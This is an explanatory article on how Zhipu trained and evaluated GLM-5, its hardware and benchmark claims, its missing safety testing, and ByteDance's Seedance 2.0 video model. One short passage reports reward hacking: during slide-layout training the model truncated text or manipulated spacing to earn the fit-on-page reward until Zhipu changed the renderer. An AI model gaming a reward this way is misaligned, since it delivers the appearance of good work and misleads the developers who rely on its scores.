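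Three rounds of reinforcement learning followed, in which the model tries tasks and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The first round covered reasoning in mathematics, science and code, including problems that require tools. Zhipu picked problems that GLM-4.7 rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, could solve. It describes this as a filter for difficulty, which differs from the distillation American companies later complained about.

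The method for this round builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek published in 2024. The model answers the same question many times, 32 in GLM-5's case, and the procedure compares each answer with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 8 of the 32 answers are right and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If the model always gets a question right, or always gets it wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, which is one reason to filter for difficulty.

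Sparse attention caused a problem during reinforcement learning. Zhipu generates answers with one program and trains the model with another, and the two can give slightly different probabilities for the same token. With DSA, they can also select different earlier tokens to attend to. When Zhipu used fast selection routines that could give different results for the same input, performance collapsed after a few training steps. Switching to a slower routine that always makes the same selection solved the problem. Zhipu also kept the indexer fixed during this stage.

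### Training on long agent tasks

The second round of reinforcement learning trained GLM-5 to work as an agent. Zhipu built more than 10,000 practice tasks from real software projects in nine programming languages, each with tests that check whether the agent's change works. It added thousands of command-line tasks and search questions that require evidence from several web pages.

These tasks take very different amounts of time. Suppose 31 of 32 attempts finish in ten minutes, the last takes an hour, and each has an equal share of the chips. If training has to wait for all 32, the chips generating them are idle for about 80% of the hour on average.

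Zhipu therefore put generation and training on separate chips. One group of chips keeps generating attempts without waiting for the slowest to finish. Whenever enough attempts have finished, the system sends them as a batch to the other group, which updates the model. From time to time, the system copies the new parameters to the generating chips. On its GitHub page for GLM-5, Zhipu calls the system "slime" and says the aim was to make reinforcement learning efficient enough for a large model. The system can run more than 1,000 attempts at once.

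The drawback is that the model keeps changing during an attempt. An agent might start a task with one version and finish with another several updates newer, and the model may have changed again by the time the attempt is used for training. GRPO normally corrects for such differences by comparing the current model with the one that produced the answer. Here that would mean storing many old versions and working out which one wrote each token.

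Zhipu's solution is to record the probability of each token at the moment the model writes it. The training then tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

L(θ) = Eₜ[ f(rₜ) × Âₜ × log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where

rₜ = π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ÷ π_rollout(aₜ | sₜ)

and f(rₜ) equals rₜ if rₜ lies between 1 − ε_ℓ and 1 + ε_h, and 0 otherwise.

- θ stands for the model's parameters, which training adjusts.
- aₜ is the token that the agent wrote at step t, and sₜ is everything that came before it.
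- π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the current model gives to that token. Raising its logarithm makes the model more likely to write the token again.
- Âₜ is the advantage. It is positive if the attempt did better than others at the same task, and negative if it did worse, in which case training makes the token less likely.
- π_rollout(aₜ | sₜ) is the recorded probability from when the agent wrote the token.
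- rₜ compares the two probabilities. It is 1 if the model has not changed its view of the token since then.
- f removes tokens for which the two probabilities have moved too far apart. ε_ℓ and ε_h set the limits.
- Eₜ means the average over all the tokens.

Zhipu doesn't give the limits for this round, but it used 0.2 and 0.28 for a similar purpose in the reasoning round. With those values, the formula would keep only tokens with a ratio between 0.8 and 1.28. If the agent wrote a token with a probability of 0.50 and the current model gives it 0.55, the ratio is 1.1 and the token is kept with a weight of 1.1. If the current model gives it only 0.10, the ratio is 0.2 and the token is dropped, because the old attempt is no longer much of a guide to what the current model would do at that point.

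The formula is a compromise, since it discards some data and, as Zhipu acknowledges, leaves some bias in the rest. Zhipu reports that training became more stable but gives no figures.

The system also discards an attempt if the oldest model version involved is too far out of date, or if the agent failed only because its test environment crashed. It passes on the exact tokens the agent wrote instead of plain text, because the training program might split the same text into different tokens and then reward the wrong ones.

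Agents can also earn rewards in ways their developers didn't intend. When Zhipu trained the model to make presentation slides, it rewarded layouts where everything fit on the page. The model sometimes achieved this by cutting off text that was too long or manipulating the spacing. Zhipu changed the program that displays the slides so that these tricks no longer worked.

### General training and distillation

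The third round covered everyday uses such as writing, translation, role-play and answering questions. Right and wrong are harder to define for these tasks, so Zhipu judged the answers using fixed rules and two kinds of models. It also included answers by human experts, because models that learn only from other models' writing tend to become wordy and formulaic.

A model trained in stages can lose earlier skills while learning new ones. DeepSeek avoided this with V3.2 by combining reasoning, agent work and general behaviour in a single round of reinforcement learning. Zhipu kept the rounds separate and added a final stage to recover the lost skills.

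In that stage, the versions of GLM-5 saved at the end of earlier stages act as teachers. The current model writes an answer, and for each token the procedure compares the teacher's probability with its own:

advantage = log( teacher's probability ÷ current model's probability )

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the current model gives it 0.3, the advantage is log 2, or about 0.7, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher's probability is lower, the advantage is negative. Because each token gets its own feedback, the model needs to answer each question only once instead of 32 times. This is distillation in the technical sense, but the teachers were earlier versions of GLM-5.

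### Running GLM-5 on Chinese chips

Zhipu adapted GLM-5 to seven Chinese chip platforms: Huawei's Ascend, Moore Threads, Hygon, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, MetaX and Enflame. The US restricts exports of advanced Nvidia chips to China, so supporting these platforms gave Chinese customers more ways to run the model. That probably mattered a good deal to Zhipu, which earns most of its revenue by installing models on clients' own machines.

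The technical report gives details only for Ascend. The first problem was memory, since GLM-5 takes up about 1.5 terabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter. To fit it on a single Huawei server, the Atlas 800T A3, Zhipu stored the experts' parameters in four bits each, a quarter of the usual size, and used eight bits for the attention layers and some other parts. Because the experts hold most of the parameters, this shrinks the model to somewhat more than 370 gigabytes.

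Zhipu then wrote special programs for the operations that were slow on Ascend. One does the indexer's scoring and selection in a single pass. Another runs the sparse attention while fetching the selected tokens from memory, and a third combines 13 small preparatory operations. GLM-5 depends on DSA, so Zhipu had to make DeepSeek's method run efficiently on Huawei's hardware.

Zhipu claims that one Chinese server now matches "dual-GPU international clusters" and that the cost of running the model on long texts fell by half. The company does not name the foreign chips or give any speeds, so the comparison is hard to judge.

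### Which chips Zhipu used for training

Running a finished model, called inference, takes far less computing than training one and is easier to move to new hardware. A company can train a model on Nvidia chips and later run it on Huawei's Ascend chips, so the work on Ascend doesn't show which chips Zhipu used to train GLM-5.

Some websites nevertheless claimed that Zhipu had trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei chips. A post on Hugging Face attributed the claim to Reuters but noted that Zhipu had not confirmed it. The Reuters story of 11 February, however, reported that Zhipu had developed the model "using domestically manufactured chips for inference". Inference means running a model rather than developing it, so this awkward wording may have caused the misunderstanding. The Decoder wrote that GLM-5 runs on both Nvidia and Chinese chips.

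Zhipu does not name its training chips in the technical report, but some clues suggest it used Nvidia's. One of the selection routines that failed during reinforcement learning was written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. This is not proof, because some Chinese chipmakers offer ways to adapt CUDA programs. Zhipu also generated answers during reinforcement learning in an eight-bit floating-point format, whereas its Ascend version uses whole-number formats. Bai and colleagues ran their speed tests on Nvidia H100s, so researchers at Tsinghua or Zhipu had access to at least a few.

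The strongest argument against the Huawei claim is probably that Zhipu never made it. Training a model of this size without Nvidia chips would have been a remarkable achievement, which a newly listed company would have had good reason to announce. In June, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) presented five models trained on Chinese chips. The article's keywords include GLM-Image, Zhipu's image generator, but not GLM-5.

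Later reports also suggest that Zhipu did not train GLM-5 on Chinese chips. TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026) reports that Zhipu finished the data centre only in July. In August, 21st Century Business Herald's *GLM5.3Flash训练线索浮现，知情人士称或依托海光DCU等国产算力* (2026) cited an unnamed source who suggested that Hygon and other Chinese chips may have helped to train the later GLM-5.3-Flash. This would hardly have been news if Zhipu had already trained GLM-5, its flagship, on Chinese chips.

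The American government put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, which bars the company from buying Nvidia's H100 and H200. But Zhipu could still have used chips it already owned or rented chips from others. It most likely trained GLM-5 at least partly on Nvidia chips, though only Zhipu could confirm this.

### What it means that GLM-5 rests on DeepSeek's methods

The table shows the main techniques that Zhipu took from DeepSeek and what it changed.

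| Technique | DeepSeek's model or paper | Zhipu's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed memory for attention (MLA) | DeepSeek-V2, 2024 | Separate adjustment of each head, and fewer but wider heads |
| An extra layer that guesses tokens ahead | DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | Three layers with shared parameters |
| Learning from groups of answers (GRPO) | DeepSeekMath, 2024 | A filter for mismatched probabilities, and a new formula for long agent tasks |
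| Sparse attention (DSA) | DeepSeek-V3.2, 2025 | A much shorter conversion, and a stable selection routine |

Some of the ideas GLM-5 took from DeepSeek, such as predicting several tokens at once, came from earlier research outside DeepSeek. Zhipu also contributed a good deal itself, particularly the system for training on long agent tasks and the work on Chinese chips.

Still, the borrowing weakens the case for calling GLM-5 a "DeepSeek moment". In January 2025 people were surprised by how cheaply DeepSeek had built a strong model. GLM-5's most important saving came from a method that DeepSeek had already published and used in one of its own models. An engineer who had followed DeepSeek's papers would have recognised much of the design. GLM-5's abilities could still have surprised people, but judging them requires test results.

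Hugging Face took the adoption of DSA as a strong sign that DeepSeek still had a significant lead in model architecture. That seems fair for the published designs, but it is weaker evidence about the companies' overall strength, since adopting a good method that is free can simply be sensible. A lead in published methods also does not last long if competitors can adopt them quickly. DeepSeek introduced DSA in an experimental model in September 2025, and Zhipu released GLM-5, which uses it, less than five months later.

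Bai and colleagues found that neighbouring layers select 70% to 100% of the same tokens, so most of the indexers are unnecessary. When they kept a carefully chosen quarter of GLM-5's indexers, the average score on long-text tests fell only from 78.4 to 78.0. DeepSeek could also benefit by trying this on its own models. In October, *LatentIndex* (2026) tested another improvement on both V3.2 and GLM-5, and reduced the memory that V3.2's indexers need by 61%.

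## How good GLM-5 was: the anonymous trial, Zhipu's tests and outside tests

Programmers used GLM-5 for free under the name Pony Alpha for several days before Zhipu told them what it was. *Pony Alpha* (2026), the model's page on the OpenRouter marketplace, describes it as "an early testing version of GLM-5", so it may have differed a little from the model Zhipu released the following week.

### The anonymous trial

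In an anonymous release, a developer offers a new model under an invented name, usually for free, and reveals itself later. This lets the developer see how the model handles real work. OpenRouter warned that Pony Alpha's provider logged every prompt and answer and might use them to improve the model. American companies had released models this way before. According to Hugging Face, Quasar Alpha turned out to be OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and Sherlock Alpha was Grok 4.1 Fast, from Elon Musk's xAI. Zhipu did it again in August with a model called Ox Alpha, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026).

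Pony Alpha processed more than 40 billion tokens on its first day, according to Hugging Face, which gives no source for the number. At GLM-5's launch prices of $1 per million tokens read and $3.20 per million written, 40 billion tokens would have cost between $40,000 and $128,000. The total doesn't necessarily mean a lot of people tried the model, because an agent rereads the growing record of its work at every step. If a long coding session used two million tokens, 20,000 sessions would have reached 40 billion.

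Zhipu later said in its technical report that, among users who guessed what the model was, 25% said Claude Sonnet 5 (an Anthropic model that people were expecting), 20% said DeepSeek, 10% said Grok and the remaining 45% correctly said GLM-5. Zhipu calls the figures preliminary and doesn't say how many guesses it counted or when people made them.

The timing matters because on 8 February a programmer published strong evidence that the model was Zhipu's. In *Identifying Pony Alpha*, davedean (2026) examined the model's tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. Developers tend to keep their own tokenizer for years, and users can see how many tokens each request takes. davedean sent Pony Alpha 17 short strings and compared the token counts with those of four known tokenizers. Zhipu's older GLM-4 tokenizer matched on 16 strings, Alibaba's on 11, and DeepSeek's and Meta's on 10 each. A row of 15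 digits took nine tokens on both Pony Alpha and GLM-4, but 15 on Alibaba's tokenizer and five on the other two. The only mismatch with GLM-4 was a string of emoji, which davedean took as a sign of a small update.

The model also sometimes named itself as GLM when users asked in the right way, according to Hugging Face. The coding tool Kilo, which offered Pony Alpha to its users, had hinted that it was a new version of a popular open-source model. Taibo's *Insiders* (2026) said this left only DeepSeek's V4 or GLM-5, and on 10 February it cited unnamed insiders who said Pony Alpha was GLM-5.

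The trial is too weak to support Zhipu's view that it silenced doubts about whether Chinese models could compete at the frontier. Zhipu called the feedback "pure and unbiased", and hiding the name probably did help with some users who would otherwise have dismissed a Chinese model. More than a third of the guesses were for an American model, which is a good sign, but people were also guessing from rumours about which models were due. The users had chosen to try Pony Alpha and paid nothing for it, and nobody gave the same tasks to a second model for comparison. Zhipu published the guesses but no figures on how often the model succeeded.

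LMArena is a better blind test. People type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer, so both models get the same request and price plays no part. The voters are still self-selected, though, and may reward a pleasant style over a correct answer. GLM-5 scored 1452 for text, which put it first among open-weight models and 11th overall, according to Hugging Face. Zhipu describes this as on a par with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A company can have several versions of a model on the list, so fewer than ten companies may have been ahead of Zhipu.

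### Zhipu's comparison with other models

The technical report compares GLM-5 with six other models on 21 rows of test results. The table below gives seven of those rows. Scores are percentages except in the last row, where a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and the score is its final bank balance.

| Test | GLM-5 | GLM-4.7 | Kimi K2.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
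|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, without tools) | 30.5 | 24.8 | 31.5 | 25.1 | 35.4 | 37.2 | 28.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.6 | 82.4 | 92.4 | 91.9 | 87.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software) | 77.8 | 73.8 | 76.8 | 73.1 | 80.0 | 76.2 | 80.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 56.2 | 41.0 | 50.8 | 39.3 | 54.0 | 54.2 | 59.3 |
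| BrowseComp (hard web searches, with memory management) | 75.9 | 67.5 | 74.9 | 67.6 | 65.8 | 59.2 | 57.8 |
| Tool-Decathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 39.2 | 23.8 | 27.8 | 35.2 | 46.3 | 36.4 | 43.5 |
| Vending-Bench 2 | $4,432 | $2,377 | $1,198 | $1,034 | $3,591 | $5,478 | $4,967 |

GLM-5 was clearly ahead of the other open-weight models. It beat DeepSeek's V3.2 on 20 of the 21 rows and tied on the other, a mathematics competition. It beat Kimi K2.5 on 17 of the 20 rows where both have a score. The American models were harder to beat. GLM-5 came first on only two rows, both versions of BrowseComp, and Opus 4.5 was ahead of it on all five rows for coding, which Zhipu had made its speciality. Hugging Face lists GLM-5 ahead of GPT-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified, but it gives GPT-5.2 75.4%, whereas Zhipu's own table gives it 80.0%.

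Opus 4.5 was also no longer Anthropic's best model. Shortly before GLM-5 came out, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex. Zhipu included neither in this table.

Zhipu ran most of the tests on GLM-5 itself and describes the settings in enough detail to show that some comparisons are uneven. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, GLM-5 scored 50.4% and Opus 4.5 43.4%. But GLM-5, which can't read images, answered only the text questions, while the American models' scores cover the whole exam. Zhipu also reports that GLM-5 beats Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench, scoring 60.7%, once ambiguous instructions are fixed, but its table has no Opus 4.5 score for the corrected version.

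Scores also depend on the software around a model. On Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 39.3% with one agent framework and 46.4% with another. GLM-4.7 was slightly ahead with the first, at 41.0%, but well behind with the second, at 32.8%. The GLM-4.7 model card lists 41.0% for GLM-4.7 and 46.4% for DeepSeek, so it seems to have compared scores from different frameworks.

The two BrowseComp wins have a similar problem. A search agent collects so many web pages that they crowd its context window, and it does better if the software deletes old ones. In the row labelled as having no context management, GLM-5 scored 62.0% and Kimi K2.5 scored 60.6%. But Zhipu kept only the five most recent search results in full for that run, and without this GLM-5 scored 55.3%. For the other row, Zhipu says in one place that it used the same method as DeepSeek and Moonshot, and in another that it reached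 75.9% by combining that method with its own. These methods may have given GLM-5 a small advantage over Kimi K2.5 in both rows, and it led by less than two points in each.

Even so, GLM-5 was the best open-weight model on most of these tests and a little behind the best American models. Andon Labs, an outside company, found the same when it ran Vending-Bench 2.

### Single requirements and whole tasks

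Zhipu also built its own test, CC-Bench-V2, to measure whether a model can complete realistic programming jobs. In the largest part, the model has to build 220 small web applications with 949 requirements in total. One is a drawing tool where the user can choose a brush, use an eraser and save the picture. A second AI agent then clicks through each finished application and decides whether it meets each requirement.

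The first two rows below combine Zhipu's separate results for three ways of building web pages, weighted by the number of requirements or tasks.

| Part of CC-Bench-V2 | GLM-5 | GLM-4.7 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web applications: single requirements met (calculated) | 75% | 58% | 77% |
| Web applications: all requirements met (calculated) | 36% | 28% | 48% |
| Changes to server software | 25.8% | 19.6% | 26.9% |
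| Finding the right file in a large project | 65.6% | 47.8% | 64.5% |
| Chains of changes that build on each other | 52.3% | 43.0% | 61.6% |

GLM-5 met almost as many single requirements as Opus 4.5 but finished far fewer applications. One might expect this, since small differences add up when everything has to work. If a model meets each requirement with probability p, independently of the others, it meets all n requirements of a task with probability pⁿ. With 4.3 requirements per task, that gives:

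GLM-5: 0.75^4.3 ≈ 0.29

Opus 4.5: 0.77^4.3 ≈ 0.33

The difference in individual requirements would explain a gap of about four points, but the actual gap was 11. Both models finished more tasks than the formula predicts, which means their failures were concentrated in some of the applications, Opus 4.5's more so than GLM-5's. Opus 4.5 either got an application right or got several things wrong, while GLM-5 more often left one or two things broken in an application that otherwise worked. With Vue, one of the three ways of building pages, GLM-5 met more of the requirements than Opus 4.5 (77.1% against 74.3%) but finished only 16 of the 49 applications, while Opus 4.5 finished 23.

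Hugging Face reported that GLM-5 had achieved "74.8% end-to-end correctness" on this test, but that number is the average for individual requirements. The share of applications that worked from end to end was about half that.

The chained tasks show a related weakness. In these, the model makes a series of changes to the same project, each building on the last. Zhipu admits to a significant gap and says a poor early edit can quietly break later steps. This is awkward for a model that Zhipu presented as a move from writing snippets of code to engineering whole systems, though GLM-5 did improve a good deal on GLM-4.7.

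An in-house test deserves some suspicion, because a company can choose tasks that suit its model. The judge was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also drafted the lists of requirements before human experts revised them. If that introduced a bias, it may well have favoured Opus 4.5. Zhipu checked the judge against human experts on 130 requirements, and they agreed on 94%. With four requirements per application, and errors spread evenly, the judge would get at least one wrong in nearly a quarter of applications, so the figures for whole applications are less precise than they look.

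### Old bugs and new ones

Most coverage of GLM-5 mentioned its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs from 12 public Python projects. Nearly half of the bugs (231) come from the web framework Django. GLM-5 scored 77.8%, fixing 389 of the bugs, 20 more than GLM-4.7.

Zhipu ran the test with a prompt tailored to GLM-5. In February the makers of SWE-bench ran the current models with the same simple agent and prompt for all. Willison (2026) published the results in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*. Every model that also appears in Zhipu's table scored lower than it did there.

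| Model | Score in Zhipu's table | Score in SWE-bench's own run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 76.8% | −4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 72.8% | −7.2 |
| GLM-5 | 77.8% | 72.8% | −5.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 71.4% | −5.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73.1% | 70.8% | −2.3 |

GLM-5's score fell about as much as the others', so Zhipu does not seem to have inflated it more than is usual. GPT-5.2's score fell the most, but SWE-bench ran it at a lower reasoning setting than the one in Zhipu's table. GLM-5's lead over DeepSeek's V3.2 shrank from 4.7 points to 2.0.

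The bugs and their solutions have been public since 2023, so a model may have seen them in training and partly remember the answers. Researchers call this contamination, and a common setup doesn't prevent it. GLM-5's training data contained about 10 million software problems and fixes, which could easily have included some of these bugs unless Zhipu filtered them out.

SWE-rebench avoids this by using new bugs. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated system that has collected more than 21,000 tasks from GitHub, where programmers share code. The public ranking keeps adding new tasks and marks any result where a bug is older than the model. SWE-rebench runs every model five times with the same prompts. Scores are lower than on SWE-bench Verified, partly because nobody has checked by hand that each bug can be fixed from its description.

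On the bugs from January 2026, GLM-5 fixed 42.1% and GLM-4.7 fixed 41.3%. Zhipu printed both numbers in the technical report, along with their standard errors, which measure how much an average over five runs would vary by luck. They were 1.21 points for GLM-5 and 2.12 for GLM-4.7. The standard error of the difference is:

√(1.21² + 2.12²) ≈ 2.44 points

The gain of 0.8 points is only a third of that. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would turn up about three times out of four. AI-Radar (2026) reports that the January round had 48 tasks. With five runs per task, each model made 240 attempts, so GLM-5 succeeded about 101 times and GLM-4.7 about 99 times. The older GLM-4.7 solved 27 tasks at least once in five runs, compared with 24 for GLM-5.

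The data are too uncertain to show that GLM-5 was no better than GLM-4.7 at fixing bugs, or that its gain on SWE-bench Verified came from memory. A 95% confidence interval for the difference between the models runs from about −4.0 to +5.6 points, which includes both no gain and the four-point gain that Zhipu reported. The interval is also too narrow, because the standard errors cover only the variation between repeated runs of the same 48 tasks, not the variation from choosing different tasks.

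Contamination also does not fully explain the gain. GLM-4.7 came out two years after the bugs became public, so its training data could have included them too. Contamination would raise GLM-5's score relative to GLM-4.7's only if GLM-5, the larger model, had been trained on more of the bugs or had memorized them better. The tailored prompt is another possible cause. Results on new bugs do not clearly support the four-point gain on old ones.

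Zhipu concluded from the January results that GLM-5 "can effectively generalize" to new problems. Judging by the score alone, this is fair, since GLM-5 came within two points of Opus 4.5 (43.8%), though it was further behind Opus 4.6 (52.9%). Zhipu's table shows GLM-5 as the best open-weight model in this round, but it omits Moonshot's older Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 43.8% according to AI-Radar.

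AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* (2026) lists GLM-5 in joint third place in the next round with 62.8%, behind Opus 4.6 with 65.3% and one version of GPT-5.2 with 64.4%. SWE-rebench had changed the tasks, removed a limit of 80 steps per attempt and dropped the worked example from the prompt, so the rise from 42.1% does not mean that the model had improved. The ranking is only slightly more useful, because the round had 57 tasks, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench*, and a single task is therefore worth 1.75 points. GLM-5 was between one and two tasks behind Opus 4.6 and about one task ahead of DeepSeek's V3.2, which scored 60.9%.

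AI Productivity took the changes in ranking between the old and new bugs as a strong sign that some models had seen the old ones. With so few tasks, chance could also have changed the rankings. This round gives little sign that GLM-5 had seen the old bugs, as it ranked slightly higher on the new ones than it did in SWE-bench's own run on the old ones.

### Artificial Analysis

GLM-5 scored 50 on version 4.0 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. GLM-4.7 scored 42. Artificial Analysis noted that no open-weight model had reached 50 on this version before. GLM-5 scored 63 on the index's agent section, third among all models.

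Much of the gain came from GDPval-AA, a test of office work such as analysing data and preparing presentations. It uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that one model's work beats another's depends on the difference in their ratings:

P(win) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

The technical report lists a rating of 1,409 for GLM-5 and 1,198 for GLM-4.7, a 211-point difference that means GLM-5 should win about 77% of the time. It should win 51% of the time against Opus 4.5, rated 1,400, and about 42% against GPT-5.2, rated 1,462. Zhipu did not run the test behind these ratings, which show a much larger improvement over GLM-4.7 than SWE-rebench does. Andon Labs also found a large improvement on Vending-Bench 2. There is therefore good evidence that GLM-5 was better than its predecessor at long and varied agent tasks, but it is unclear whether it was better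 at fixing a single bug.

The press paid more attention to the result on hallucinations, or made-up answers. AA-Omniscience, one of the ten tests, consists of factual questions. A model gains points for right answers, loses points for wrong ones and loses nothing for declining to answer. GLM-5 scored −1, up from −36 for GLM-4.7. VentureBeat (2026) wrote that GLM-5 now led the whole industry "in knowledge reliability".

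Artificial Analysis made a narrower claim, that GLM-5 had the lowest hallucination rate among the models it tested because the model declined to answer more often. The score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so a score just below zero still means slightly more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose a model gets 20 questions out of 100 right and 56 wrong, for a score of −36. If it then declines 35 of the questions it used to get wrong, its score rises to −1 although it knows nothing new. The added caution is still an improvement, because a programmer is better off with "I don't know" than with an invented function.

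GLM-5 also used about 110 million tokens to complete all the tests, down from 170 million for GLM-4.7. Artificial Analysis estimated that running the tests on GLM-5 cost about $547. It found the model good value compared with the American models, though Opus 4.6 used tokens more efficiently.

Newer models have since scored much higher. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 reached 60 on the index in August, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Artificial Analysis had revised the index by then, so that score isn't directly comparable with GLM-5's.

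### Safety testing

The technical report on GLM-5 contains no safety testing. Its evaluation chapter covers reasoning, coding, agent work, translation, conversation, instruction following, factual knowledge and tool use. Zhipu gives no results on whether the model refuses to help with weapons or crimes, how easily users can get around its refusals, or whether it deceives people when it works as an agent. The closest material is in the training chapters, which describe reducing factual errors and stopping the model from cheating on slide layouts, both meant to improve the quality of its work.

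Zhipu may have done safety tests without publishing them. It knew that other companies publish theirs, because it took some corrections to a customer-service test from the system card for Opus 4.5, a document in which Anthropic reports the model's safety tests and abilities.

The omission matters more for an open-weight model than for one available only through an API. A company can monitor its API, block abusive customers and withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. It can do none of this once people have downloaded the model's parameters, and users can train the model further to remove its refusals.

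One test in the report, CyberGym, bears on safety, although Zhipu presents it only as a measure of coding ability. It consists of 1,507 tasks based on real security flaws in software. GLM-5 solved 43.2% of them, compared with 23.5% for GLM-4.7 and 50.6% for Opus 4.5. An open-weight model had therefore nearly doubled its predecessor's score on a skill that can be used to attack software as well as repair it. Zhipu ran the test only once, but with this many tasks luck can't explain a gain of about 20 points.

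Zhipu released GLM-5's parameters at launch. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, in August the company delayed releasing GLM-5.3's parameters to test the model's safety first, because it had become better at finding and exploiting security flaws. GLM-5.3 had the best CyberGym score of any model in Zhipu's tests.

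## ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and the copyright dispute

Film studios were worried about Seedance 2.0, a video generator ByteDance released around the same time as GLM-5. It makes clips of 4 to 15 seconds with stereo sound, including speech, music and background noise. Users write a prompt and can add up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips as references. In one example from ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), the user supplies a storyboard and pictures of a character, a setting and props, and asks for a 15-second film. The model can also edit or continue an existing video.

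Seedance 2.0 generates several shots, and the cuts between them, together. This helps keep characters and scenes consistent, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. If a generator makes each shot separately, a character's face or clothes may change from one shot to the next. The first version of Seedance could already generate several shots together, as ByteDance explained in *Seedance 1.0* (2025).

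*Seedance 2.0* (2026), the paper ByteDance published on the new model in April, lists some remaining faults, including distorted sound, lips that don't match the words when several people speak, and characters who go missing or appear twice when the model continues a video.

### What ByteDance disclosed about the mechanism

The April paper is almost entirely about test results. ByteDance has not disclosed the model's size, training data or training methods, and it describes the architecture only in general terms. In the launch post, ByteDance calls it "sparse", which usually means that the model skips some computation for each piece of input, as GLM-5 does with its experts and attention. ByteDance did not explain which parts of Seedance 2.0 are sparse.

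ByteDance disclosed a little more about the previous version, which *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025) describes as a diffusion transformer. Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to real videos and having the model remove it. To make a new video, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. The transformer, a type of network also used in language models, has attention layers that relate each part of a video to the others.

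Seedance 1.5 pro had two branches, apparently one for video and one for sound, connected by a module that kept them in sync. ByteDance then trained it further on selected examples and human ratings. The company describes Seedance 2.0 as a "unified" system that generates video and sound jointly. That could mean it merged the two branches into a single network, but ByteDance hasn't confirmed this.

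### Comparison with Kling 3.0

Kuaishou, whose short-video app competes with ByteDance's Douyin, released its own video generator, Kling 3.0, in the same season. ChinaTalk considered Seedance 2.0 better because its characters were more consistent, its sound matched the picture more closely and it was easier to direct. Seedance 2.0 also did better in ByteDance's own tests. The table shows average ratings, from 1 to 5, for videos made from a text prompt.

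| Quality | Seedance 2.0 | Kling 3.0 | Google's Veo 3.1 | OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 3.75 | 3.10 | 2.73 | 2.69 |
| Picture follows the prompt | 3.43 | 2.78 | 2.59 | 2.81 |
| Aesthetics | 3.67 | 3.36 | 2.88 | 2.82 |
| Sound quality | 3.63 | 2.74 | 2.62 | 2.76 |
| Sound matches the picture | 3.75 | 2.78 | 2.54 | 2.65 |
| Sound follows the prompt | 3.56 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 2.92 |

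ByteDance also measured how closely a character in a video resembled the picture the user supplied. Seedance 2.0 scored 3.18, and Kling 3 Omni, a version of Kling 3.0, scored 2.55.

ByteDance designed the test, so it may favour what Seedance does well. But experts rated qualities such as aesthetics without knowing which model had made each clip, and ByteDance published some results that favour its competitors. When users supplied an opening frame and a video whose movement the model should copy, Kling scored 4.31 for preserving the frame, compared with Seedance's 2.71. ByteDance says this is because Kling hardly changes the opening picture, but that it produces weaker movement afterwards. Veo 3.1 was also better than Seedance at extending a video.

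Arena, formerly LMArena, independently ranks video models using blind votes between pairs of videos. On 8 April, Seedance 2.0 ranked first for text-to-video with a score of 1450, followed by a version of Veo 3.1 with 1371. Under the Elo formula, a 79-point lead means voters should prefer Seedance about 61% of the time. Seedance's score was preliminary and based on 2,702 votes, but its lead was much larger than the stated margins of error of about 15 points. No version of Kling was in the top five, so Kling 3.0 was either lower or not yet ranked.

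*ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reported that Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 soon afterwards came within 16 points of Seedance on Arena and overtook it in three of the four video categories on Artificial Analysis. By then, Seedance's closest competitor was HappyHorse, another Chinese model, rather than Kling.

### From testing to worldwide attention

Seedance 2.0 became famous before its official release. Its identifier on ByteDance's cloud service ends in 260128, which suggests this version dates from 28 January. On 11 February the filmmaker Ruairi Robinson posted a clip on X of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt. He said it had taken a "2 line prompt", according to PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026).

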